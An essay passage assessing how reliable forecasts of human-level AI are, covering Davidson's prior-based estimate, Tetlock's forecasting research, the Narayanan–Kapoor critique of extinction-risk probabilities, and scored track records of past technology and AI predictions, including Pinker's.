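The first row follows a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for cases of complete ignorance. Davidson rejected it because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years, and ambitious projects rarely go so fast. He preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and thought anything below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50 would be hard to justify.

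If a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370. Someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little when it isn't finished in decades. So on this method, a low estimate for the next ten years has to come mainly from an initial belief that the problem is very hard, and only slightly from the record of failure.

The table never gives a chance of zero, however many rows are added. A person can conclude that AGI will never arrive only by starting with a chance of exactly zero, and then no evidence can change their mind, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. Davidson gave some weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built, 10% in his central estimate. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, seventy failures raise that weight to about 12%. This lowers the chance of AGI in the next ten years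 from 2.6% to 2.3%, so even a forecaster who thinks AGI quite possibly can't be built ends up with nearly the same figure.

Pinker said "never, ever" about the singularity, which requires more than AGI. He holds that a machine could in principle do what a brain does, so he can't justify a zero probability of AGI by calling it impossible. He would have to be certain that nobody will ever build it, whether for lack of desire or lack of ability, and he has given reasons to doubt that anyone will but none to be certain.

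The method has a serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledged: the first-year chance determines most of the answer and is largely a matter of judgement. He based his range on comparisons with other projects and called all the arguments fairly weak. One comparison is with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He listed eleven examples, which took a median of 75 years to complete. But the list includes only projects that succeeded, so it can't show how many similar ones failed. Pinker would want the comparison to include nuclear-powered cars, which would lower the first-year chance.

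The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The number of AI researchers and the amount of computing power have grown very fast, so the next ten years will probably contain far more than a seventh of all the effort since 1956. When Davidson counted researchers' working years instead of calendar years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%, and when he counted computing power it rose to 15%. These figures date from 2021, when 2036 was sixteen years away. His overall estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

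Epoch AI, which published a visual guide to the report, describes the model as a sequence of yearly trials with a constant chance of success. A constant chance is obviously unrealistic, because a field is more likely to succeed as it nears its goal, and the method ignores all evidence about how close researchers are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its short-term estimates too high, since the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete may suggest that the same omission could now make them too low. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people who would then consider such evidence. As a starting point it answers Pinker well, because it produces a probability of a few per cent without relying on anyone's having imagined a thinking machine.

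### Scoring the forecasters

Anyone can produce a percentage, so forecasters need some way to show that theirs are meaningful. The usual test is *calibration*, the agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance and about seventy occur, they are well calibrated at 70%. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative, for example by giving the average frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day of the year. So researchers also use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.01, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

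From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting and scoring tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. The worst forecasters tended to explain everything by one big idea, and they did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

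That counts against being sure either that superintelligence is coming or that it isn't. The 15% came from political experts and mostly concerned events within a few years, so nobody should apply it directly to machines. Still, it is a reason for doubt when an expert says "never" about a complicated matter.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In 2011 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. They recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 500 questions over four years, such as whether a certain government would fall by a certain date. The most accurate 2% or so, whom Tetlock called *superforecasters*, continued to do well in later years, so luck can't explain much of their success. Superforecasters were well calibrated, and they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary participants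 predicted events 100 days away. About an hour of training in probability also improved people's scores.

Each of these events was unique in a sense, since a government falls on a particular date only once. Yet the forecasters' probabilities, taken together, matched what happened. This refutes the idea that a probability for an unrepeatable event is meaningless.

The tournament does not show that anyone can forecast decades ahead, because most of its questions closed within a year. In the earlier study, accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years ahead, and Tetlock wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that he knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics beyond ten years. He and his colleagues later scored some forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at judging which countries would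 acquire nuclear weapons, but not at judging which borders would change. The record of long-range technology forecasts is more relevant to AI than the record on either of these questions.

### Ignorance and the status quo

Suppose that all of these methods fail, and nobody has any idea when machines will equal people or what will happen if they do. Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, objected to concluding from this that things will probably go on as they are. He described the fallacy as arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He thought people had made the same mistake for years about when AGI would arrive, and pointed out that when nobody knows when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

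The post was a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that when printing was new, people could not tell what it would change, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He called the destruction of humanity by AI "a distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and thought society should go ahead with AI.

Alexander considered three things that Cowen might mean. One is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so the base rate (how often events of a given kind have happened) is low. Alexander answered that the rate depends on which kind of event you count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity. But he also counted about a dozen times when an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and he claimed that the newcomer wiped out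 its predecessor each time. People who argue about AI call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". Alexander's comparison is weak, because anthropologists don't agree on why those earlier species vanished, and some of them left descendants. But he only needs it to show that a base rate is no more reliable than the reasons for choosing that kind of event.

Cowen might also mean that any one future must be improbable because so many are possible. Alexander replied with a story about a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or dead, or in need of uranium, and someone clever could list a hundred such possibilities. It would be absurd to infer that the chance of their killing everyone is only 1%, because the possibilities may not be equally likely. On a third reading, Cowen meant that people should treat anything unproven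 as impossible. Alexander recalled that early in 2020, doctors had found no studies of whether the new coronavirus could pass from person to person, and reassured everyone that there was no evidence that it could.

He is right about all three arguments, but his own rule for complete ignorance is no better. He wrote that a person who is totally uncertain whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50%. Someone who knew nothing about AI would then have to give 50% to AGI by 2036 and also 50% to AGI by 2046, which leaves no chance that it arrives between those dates. Laplace's rule had the same problem. Total ignorance doesn't determine a probability, so people who have to choose one need at least some information about how such things usually go.

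The status quo also deserves more weight than Alexander gives it when such information is available. Most governments survive the next three months, and a forecaster who predicts no change will usually beat one with an exciting theory. But it doesn't follow that no change is the safe guess over fifty years, or in a field that has been changing quickly.

### Three kinds of grounds for a number

The most careful attack on AI probabilities came from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic.

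An *inductive* estimate is based on what happened in similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents. People don't agree exactly on which drivers are similar, but the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Wars and revolutions are harder to compare with one another. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

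A *deductive* estimate relies on a trusted theory. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but they have records of thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size increases. They can therefore calculate how often a disastrous impact should occur. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters start from the number of computations a human brain performs, the kind of calculation Pinker criticized with his line about pixie dust. Narayanan and Kapoor call these forecasters' assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids.

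That leaves *subjective* estimates, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a tournament in 2022, which Tetlock helped to organise, where AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. These were their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
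|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

An expert at the upper end gave an estimate at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the lower end, and few participants changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can't use forecasters' past records to decide whom to trust about very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she misreports only one question in a hundred, and those errors barely affect her score. By their calculation, being 95% sure of telling the two apart would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

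The logarithmic score penalizes the opposite mistake without limit. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor think this tempts cautious forecasters to exaggerate small risks. It is also a reason to avoid a literal "never", which is a forecast of 0%.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

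Some replies misread the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor had said explicitly that they saw nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They objected to using badly supported probabilities to justify laws that restrict what people may do. Yet in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast's presenter accused Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

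*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) gave a better answer. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, began from the fact that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and she asked by how much. In a study she cites, 23 NATO officers disagreed widely about what percentages phrases such as "almost certainly" and "very unlikely" stood for. If policymakers give up numbers, they will still rely on guesses, and the guesses will be harder to compare.

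One of Hickman's examples supports her better than she seems to have intended, because its numbers are inconsistent. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at about one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge cyberattack that uses AI, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Anyone can find this mistake with simple arithmetic, but nobody would have noticed it if the person had called the attack "unlikely" and extinction "extremely unlikely".

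Hickman also thinks it useful that forecasts change. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus's users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 28 January this had risen to 45%, and on 11 February it jumped to 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. Two weeks earlier, Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The forecast is a good example of a crowd making sense of conflicting reports, but it covers only one question. Unlike people estimating the risk of extinction, the forecasters also had satellite pictures of troops to go on and got an answer within weeks.

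A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens their own case. If no one can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that restricting AI is unnecessary. They had partly answered this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a reasonable and widely shared political principle, but deciding who has to justify a law doesn't make the size of the danger any less uncertain.

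Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker against forecasts of human-level machines than against forecasts of extinction, and they accept this to some extent. They think forecasting AI milestones is achievable and worthwhile, because the events are not so rare and a forecaster can build up a track record. The problem of telling tiny probabilities apart also disappears, because hardly anyone who forecasts AGI this century is choosing between 1% and one in a million.

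Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how forecasting questions define success. In 2024 Metaculus's users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. A machine might pass all of those and still be unable to replace a single employee. Defining success more exactly makes a question easier to score, but it may also move the question further from what people wanted to know. Correct forecasts about examinations would therefore not settle Pinker's doubts about human-level intelligence.

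## How imagined technologies and long-range forecasts have fared

Eighteen years after Pinker's statement, nobody lives in a domed city, and his other four examples haven't arrived either.

The nearest thing to a domed city was probably at the South Pole, where a dome about 50 metres wide sheltered an American research station from 1975 until a building on stilts replaced it. People have lived under water, but only a few at a time. Jacques Cousteau's team housed five men on the bed of the Red Sea for a month in 1963. The architect Frank Lloyd Wright designed a mile-high skyscraper in 1956. The tallest building today, the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, is just over half a mile high, and the Jeddah Tower, under construction in Saudi Arabia, should reach just over 0.6 miles.

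A test pilot flew a rocket belt in 1961, but it carried only enough fuel for about twenty seconds. A jet suit that went on sale in London in 2018 for £340,000 could fly for a few minutes, which would limit its owner to a very short commute. Ford built only a scale model of its nuclear-powered car in the 1950s. Pinker clearly meant a car with a reactor in it, though electric cars in France do run mostly on nuclear power, since reactors generate about two-thirds of the country's electricity.

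One of Pinker's later examples of a failed vision has since partly come true. Edge's *Leading thinkers predict technologies that will turn the world upside-down* (2008) introduced that winter's annual question, which asked what game-changing scientific ideas and developments people expected to live to see. In his answer, Pinker included "meat grown in dishes" among the visions that had failed. Winston Churchill had forecast in 1931 that within fifty years people would grow the breast or wing of a chicken separately instead of rearing the whole bird. Singapore allowed the sale of chicken grown from cells in 2020, and the United States did so in 2023. Churchill's forecast came true 39 years late if it only required such meat to exist, but it has not come true if the meat had to replace whole birds. Chicken grown from cells is rare and expensive, several American states have banned it, and farmers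 still rear whole chickens by the billion.

### Lists chosen for their failures

Pinker's list contains no successes because he was looking for failures. The futuristic fantasies of the same decades also included video calls, pocket telephones, heart transplants, machine translation and a moon landing, all of which became real.

Suppose people made 100 predictions and 45 came true. Five predictions drawn at random would all be failures only about once in 22 draws, so that result would be a reason to suspect that the true rate was lower than 45%. But someone who looks for failures will find five every time, even if 90 of the 100 had come true. Pinker could have written his list whether such predictions usually fail or usually succeed, so it is hardly any evidence either way.

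People also remember failed predictions more easily than successful ones. Once a technology arrives, it soon stops seeming futuristic. Few people on a video call think of it as a prediction that came true, but jet packs still seem futuristic and come to mind immediately.

To estimate a base rate, a researcher needs a list written before the outcomes were known and must score every item on it by a stated rule. Such lists are scarce. Open Philanthropy, for which Davidson wrote his report, searched for studies that had scored large collections of long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations. The ideal study would collect forecasts now and wait at least ten years for the results.

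### One hundred innovations from 1967

One suitable list is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Kahn, who had written the scenarios of nuclear war, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They named one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated the forecasts, and *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. The experts independently scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A score of 3 meant that it might still happen. About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

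That rule is fairly strict. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other three gave it a 3, it averaged about 2.4 and failed, although most of the panel thought it had come true. The futurist Andy Hines, who teaches at the University of Houston, later marked the same list, trying to be tough. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close. A more forgiving marker could have reported 74%.

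The judges' favourites included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave their worst scores to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and a cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. Albright divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He thought this was because computing equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and anyone could see the trend and extend it.

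This may well be why those forecasts succeeded, but a lasting trend is easier to recognise afterwards. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler invited readers to extend a trend in the speed of travel, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. Airliners now fly no faster than they did when he wrote. A forecaster in 1967 would have needed some reason to expect computers, but not aeroplanes, to keep improving.

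Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered whether they might have meant something weaker, but they also gave even odds, give or take a factor of five, to a second list of "less likely" possibilities, which included "true" artificial intelligence. That range runs from about 17% to 83%, so they must have given each of the hundred likelier innovations more than an 83% chance, yet fewer than half arrived.

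It is harder to say whether 45% is a poor result, because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how probable the same innovations were. Kahn and Wiener did very well if those experts would have expected ten of the hundred to happen, but badly if they would have expected sixty.

### Weapons for 2020

The highest score comes from a study of military forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts that five authors or groups had published between 1991 and 2000, nearly all about the year 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, each judging only subjects they knew. The average was 0.76. As in Albright's review,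 forecasts about information did better. Those about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

The scoring rule was generous. A technology counted as having arrived if a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. Kott and Perconti had a good reason, since armies often don't buy a new weapon until a war makes it necessary, and they wanted to judge the technology and not the politics. But by the same rule the £340,000 suit would make "jet packs will be available" entirely true. Some of the forecasts were predictions of failure, so sceptics as well as enthusiasts could earn points. One was that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air vehicles, while another was that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy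 other aircraft.

An earlier study by Fye and colleagues (2013) found that only 14% of forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeded, but it used a much stricter rule than Kott and Perconti. The predicted date could be off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so an event predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026. If it happened in 2012, the forecast counted as a failure, though Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success. The difference in rules probably explains a good deal of the gap between 14% and 76%, but nobody can say how much, because the two studies covered different technologies.

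In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) told NATO that the accuracy was "76% or better", depending on the definition. Their 2018 paper gives 81% if every forecast that was at least half true counts as a success, and 89% if a forecast only had to point to a field where research had advanced and was still active. The last definition is too lenient to be useful, because forecasts of commercial fusion power would have met it in every decade since the 1950s.

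Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, acknowledged another weakness: they did not look for technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had predicted. A forecaster could therefore be right about eight weapons out of ten and still fail to predict a different one that decided a war.

Their paper also describes a small study with an advantage the larger ones lack. In 1981 a group of forecasters predicted that, of 18 possible developments in mental health care, nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin for each would do that well about once in twenty attempts, so the group probably knew something, though not much.

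### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted a test closer to forecasts about AI. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had an interest in the answer. In 2022 he asked a small research company, Arb Research, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. This is a sensible way to avoid selecting people whose predictions came true, though it doesn't quite work for Clarke, who owes some of his fame to describing communications satellites in 1945.

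Arb ignored the fiction. It gathered about a third of the three men's essays, books and interviews, searched them for predictions about technology, and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated how difficult each had been, on a scale where 4 meant that the prediction went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed and 5 meant that there had been no trend to follow. These are the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead:

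| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Success rate without the ambiguous ones | Success rate if they count as wrong | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% | 25 of 62 |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that people would be able to contact friends without knowing where those friends were, but he thought robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer the common cold, but also that people would probably still be looking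 for a cure.

Karnofsky concluded that the three were collectively "mediocre" but not hopeless. They guessed off the cuff, without stating probabilities or weighing arguments, whereas today's AI forecasters put in far more work. He thought AI forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's. He also argued that Kahn and Wiener looked foolish because they were nearly certain, and that a forecaster who gave each of their hundred innovations a 45% chance would have been well calibrated.

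### A much harsher marker

Another review from 2022, by a software engineer, came to almost the opposite conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those who had made enough definite predictions. The best, the business speaker Patrick Dixon, got 10% right. Kurzweil got 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% in the part of his book that the reviewer read. Several others made few testable predictions and got essentially none right.

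The two reviews differ partly in what counted as a success. The engineer read each prediction strictly as worded, treated a near miss as a miss and left out any statement that something "may" happen, while Arb marked some statements of that kind correct. But near misses can't explain much of the gap. Counting every ambiguous prediction in Arb's table as wrong lowers the overall success rate only from 44% to 37%. Stricter reading would remove some of the successes too, and nobody has calculated how many. The engineer accepted that the three novelists would still have a much better record than his futurists.

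Most of the difference therefore probably comes from who made the predictions and what they predicted. Futurists become famous by promising enormous changes. Most of those on this list assumed that progress would accelerate in nearly every field at once, and they often knew little about the fields they discussed. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. The engineer found much better forecasters among people with detailed knowledge of a subject, such as a programmer who was right about half the time when he wrote about software. But he picked these forecasters from memory, and most of their predictions covered shorter periods, so they are a weaker comparison than the futurists.

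Kurzweil's accuracy rating depends heavily on who scores his predictions. Hines reports that Kurzweil judged 78% of his own predictions exactly right and 3% wrong. Karnofsky notes that volunteers found about as many true as false among Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, but almost three times as many false as true among his predictions about 2019.

Even the volunteers' votes on the predictions for 2019 can be counted in more than one way. Karnofsky cites the share of all votes that rated a prediction flatly false, which was 52%. If each prediction instead gets the average of its votes, only about 30% of predictions are flatly false, and the share that are fully true drops from 12% to 3%. The engineer considered the averaged figure fairer, but averaging pushes any prediction that divided the voters towards the middle of the scale, so clear successes and clear failures both look rarer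 than they were.

### Technologies without a close precedent

The success rate for a whole list of forecasts can't simply be applied to the boldest one. Kahn and Wiener's 45% is an average over items as different as the business use of computers, which was already spreading in 1967, and human hibernation, which no one knew how to begin. Giving both a 45% chance would have meant ignoring most of what people knew. Karnofsky's argument has this weakness, because a machine that equals people at every intellectual task is a much bigger change than a telephone with a screen. Kurzweil's record illustrates the problem, since his few clear successes on the engineer's count were mostly modest forecasts, such as that the economy would not collapse, and his failures included most of the spectacular ones.

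Arb's difficulty ratings allow a more direct comparison. The predictions it rated 4 or 5 have the least precedent, and 25 of the 62 it could mark came true, about 40%. That is surprisingly close to the rate for all the predictions. But these predictions come from only three writers, and Heinlein got just one of his 17 right. The raters also knew how things had turned out, and it is hard for someone who has owned a mobile phone for twenty years to judge how surprising it would have seemed in 1964.

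One could also treat human-level AI as a forecast about computing, the field in which long-range forecasters have done best. Anyone who predicted in 1967 that computing power would keep getting cheaper was right. But the successful forecasts were mostly about faster, cheaper and more widespread versions of things that already existed. Human-level AI also requires people to find out how to turn computing power into thought, as Pinker said in his remark about pixie dust, and the price of chips doesn't show how hard that will be.

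In most of these studies, between a third and three-quarters of informed people's ideas about technology thirty years ahead came true, so it is wrong to say that such ideas hardly ever do. The scored lists also show that it isn't safe to believe a forecaster who is 90% sure.

These studies are also better evidence about when technologies will arrive than about whether they eventually will. A technology that misses its deadline may still arrive, as cultured meat did, so if lateness doesn't count as failure, an old list's success rate can rise over time but not fall. The judges of Kahn and Wiener's list had a score for forecasts that might still come true. Pinker's "never, ever" has no deadline, so the absence of a singularity in 2026, or even in 2126, wouldn't prove him right.

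## How predictions about AI have fared

Enthusiasts and sceptics have both made testable predictions about AI, and both can be judged by their exact wording. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date fails if the date passes without it, and a prediction that something won't happen fails as soon as it does.

| Who | Claim | Score in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Wrong |
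| I. J. Good, 1965 | More probably than not, someone will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Wrong, though he allowed for it |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years | Open until 2038 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | It would be surprising if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | Right about 2005, otherwise open |
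| Ray Kurzweil | A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Wrong |
| Steven Pinker, 1994 | Gardeners, receptionists and cooks are safe from machines for decades | Right |
| Steven Pinker, 2008 | The singularity will never come | Open for ever, unless it comes |

### The enthusiasts' dates

Simon, who had also expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967, made the clearest mistake. By 1985 no machine could do the work of a cleaner or a translator, and the most admired programs were the expert systems that the Dreyfus brothers were criticising. Good was more careful, saying only that his prediction was "more probable than not". A forecaster who says this expects to be wrong fairly often, so one failure doesn't show that Good's probability was a bad one.

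Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program managed this by 2000, but chatbots have since done it in short tests.

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a second forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion operations a second to match the brain, and expected that much power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both arrived early, and by 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 was fast enough. Desktop computers did not begin to think that year, which supports Pinker's remark about pixie dust. Enthusiasts usually combined predictions about hardware with predictions about what people would manage to do with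 it, but they have been much better at predicting the hardware.

Kurzweil's date is about three years away, and whether his prediction comes true depends a lot on which test he meant. He made a $20,000 bet on it in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under the bet's rules, the judges question each candidate for two hours, which is a far harder test than Turing's five minutes.

### What the sceptics ruled out

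Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no chess program would ever be able to beat everyone, because a program that good would have general intelligence and might not feel like playing chess. He labelled this a speculation. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov. Hofstadter had made the same sort of mistake about chess as Dreyfus, though he accepted the result more readily. In 1996, after an earlier match, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

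His later change of mind was much larger. In 2008 he doubted that the singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. During the arguments about GPT-3 in 2022 he was still mostly struck by its blunders, but Aaronson reported that he was also terrified of how powerful such systems would become. By the summer of 2023 he was telling an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse humanity. Nothing has yet refuted his 2008 forecast, but his change of mind shows that he now has little confidence in it.

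Pinker's forecast in *The Language Instinct* (1994) was a good one. He wrote that for AI the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard, and that a four-year-old who recognises a face, lifts a pencil or answers a question is doing something engineers find extremely difficult. So he expected machines to threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure for decades. Thirty-two years later, large numbers of people still work as gardeners, receptionists and cooks. Receptionists look the least safe of the three, because machines could answer questions long before they could weed a flower bed. His prediction about which jobs were in danger has less support, because analysts and engineers haven't disappeared.

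Pinker's record on language models is harder to score, because the harshest account of it comes from an opponent. Alexander accuses Pinker of believing, at each new GPT model from 2019 onwards, that AI was unlikely to get more intelligent. In 2022 the argument was about sums that GPT-3 often got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if there were two and someone adds another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. If that was Pinker's guess, it failed within a year, when GPT-4 came out.

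But in his 2022 essay Pinker mainly asked whether size alone would be enough. The models that followed GPT-3 were bigger, but their builders also rewarded them for correct answers, let them write out their working at length, and gave them tools such as calculators. So the disappearance of the blunders is good evidence that engineers could get rid of them, but much weaker evidence that size alone did it.

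In 2023 Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that ChatGPT could not work out whether a woman who was alive at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon had been alive at noon. This was a fair observation at the time rather than a prediction. Alexander also quotes him as saying of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". That leaves room for slower improvement, and whether the doubt was justified depends on the measure. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, doubling every few months, while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year.

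Alexander's charge is therefore partly right. Pinker never gave a date or a score that models would fail to reach, so it is hard to show that he was plainly wrong. But anyone who used his examples to predict what the next models couldn't do would have been badly wrong.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

Famous predictions are a poor sample for the same reason that Pinker's list of domed cities is. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger sample. Researchers at the institute that Yudkowsky founded had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, and 95 of them included a date for something like human-level intelligence. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the person gave a range.

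The experts' dates varied widely, often by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones. A cynic would say that this is soon enough to make the work seem important and late enough that nobody will check during the forecaster's career. The evidence was weaker for another cynical theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

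The study's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predicted the same things, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data have no column for whether a person was an expert, only one for how the person reached the prediction. One category in that column, "expert authority", applied to exactly 62 entries. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. The journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made the error.

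Armstrong also sorted the predictions by occupation. Among people working specifically on general intelligence, 54% of the predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. The people working on general intelligence expect it soonest, which could be because they know more or because pessimists choose other work.

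Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that fifteen predictions that had already failed looked just like the rest. This is less worrying than it sounds, because only predictions with fairly short deadlines could have failed by 2012. A prediction made in 1970 for 2030, for example, could not have.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with the duplicates removed, which had 65 predictions at the last count. Six of them date from before 1980, and all six predicted AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of that would have been one in 64, the same as tossing six heads in a row. So the early forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. But predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away.

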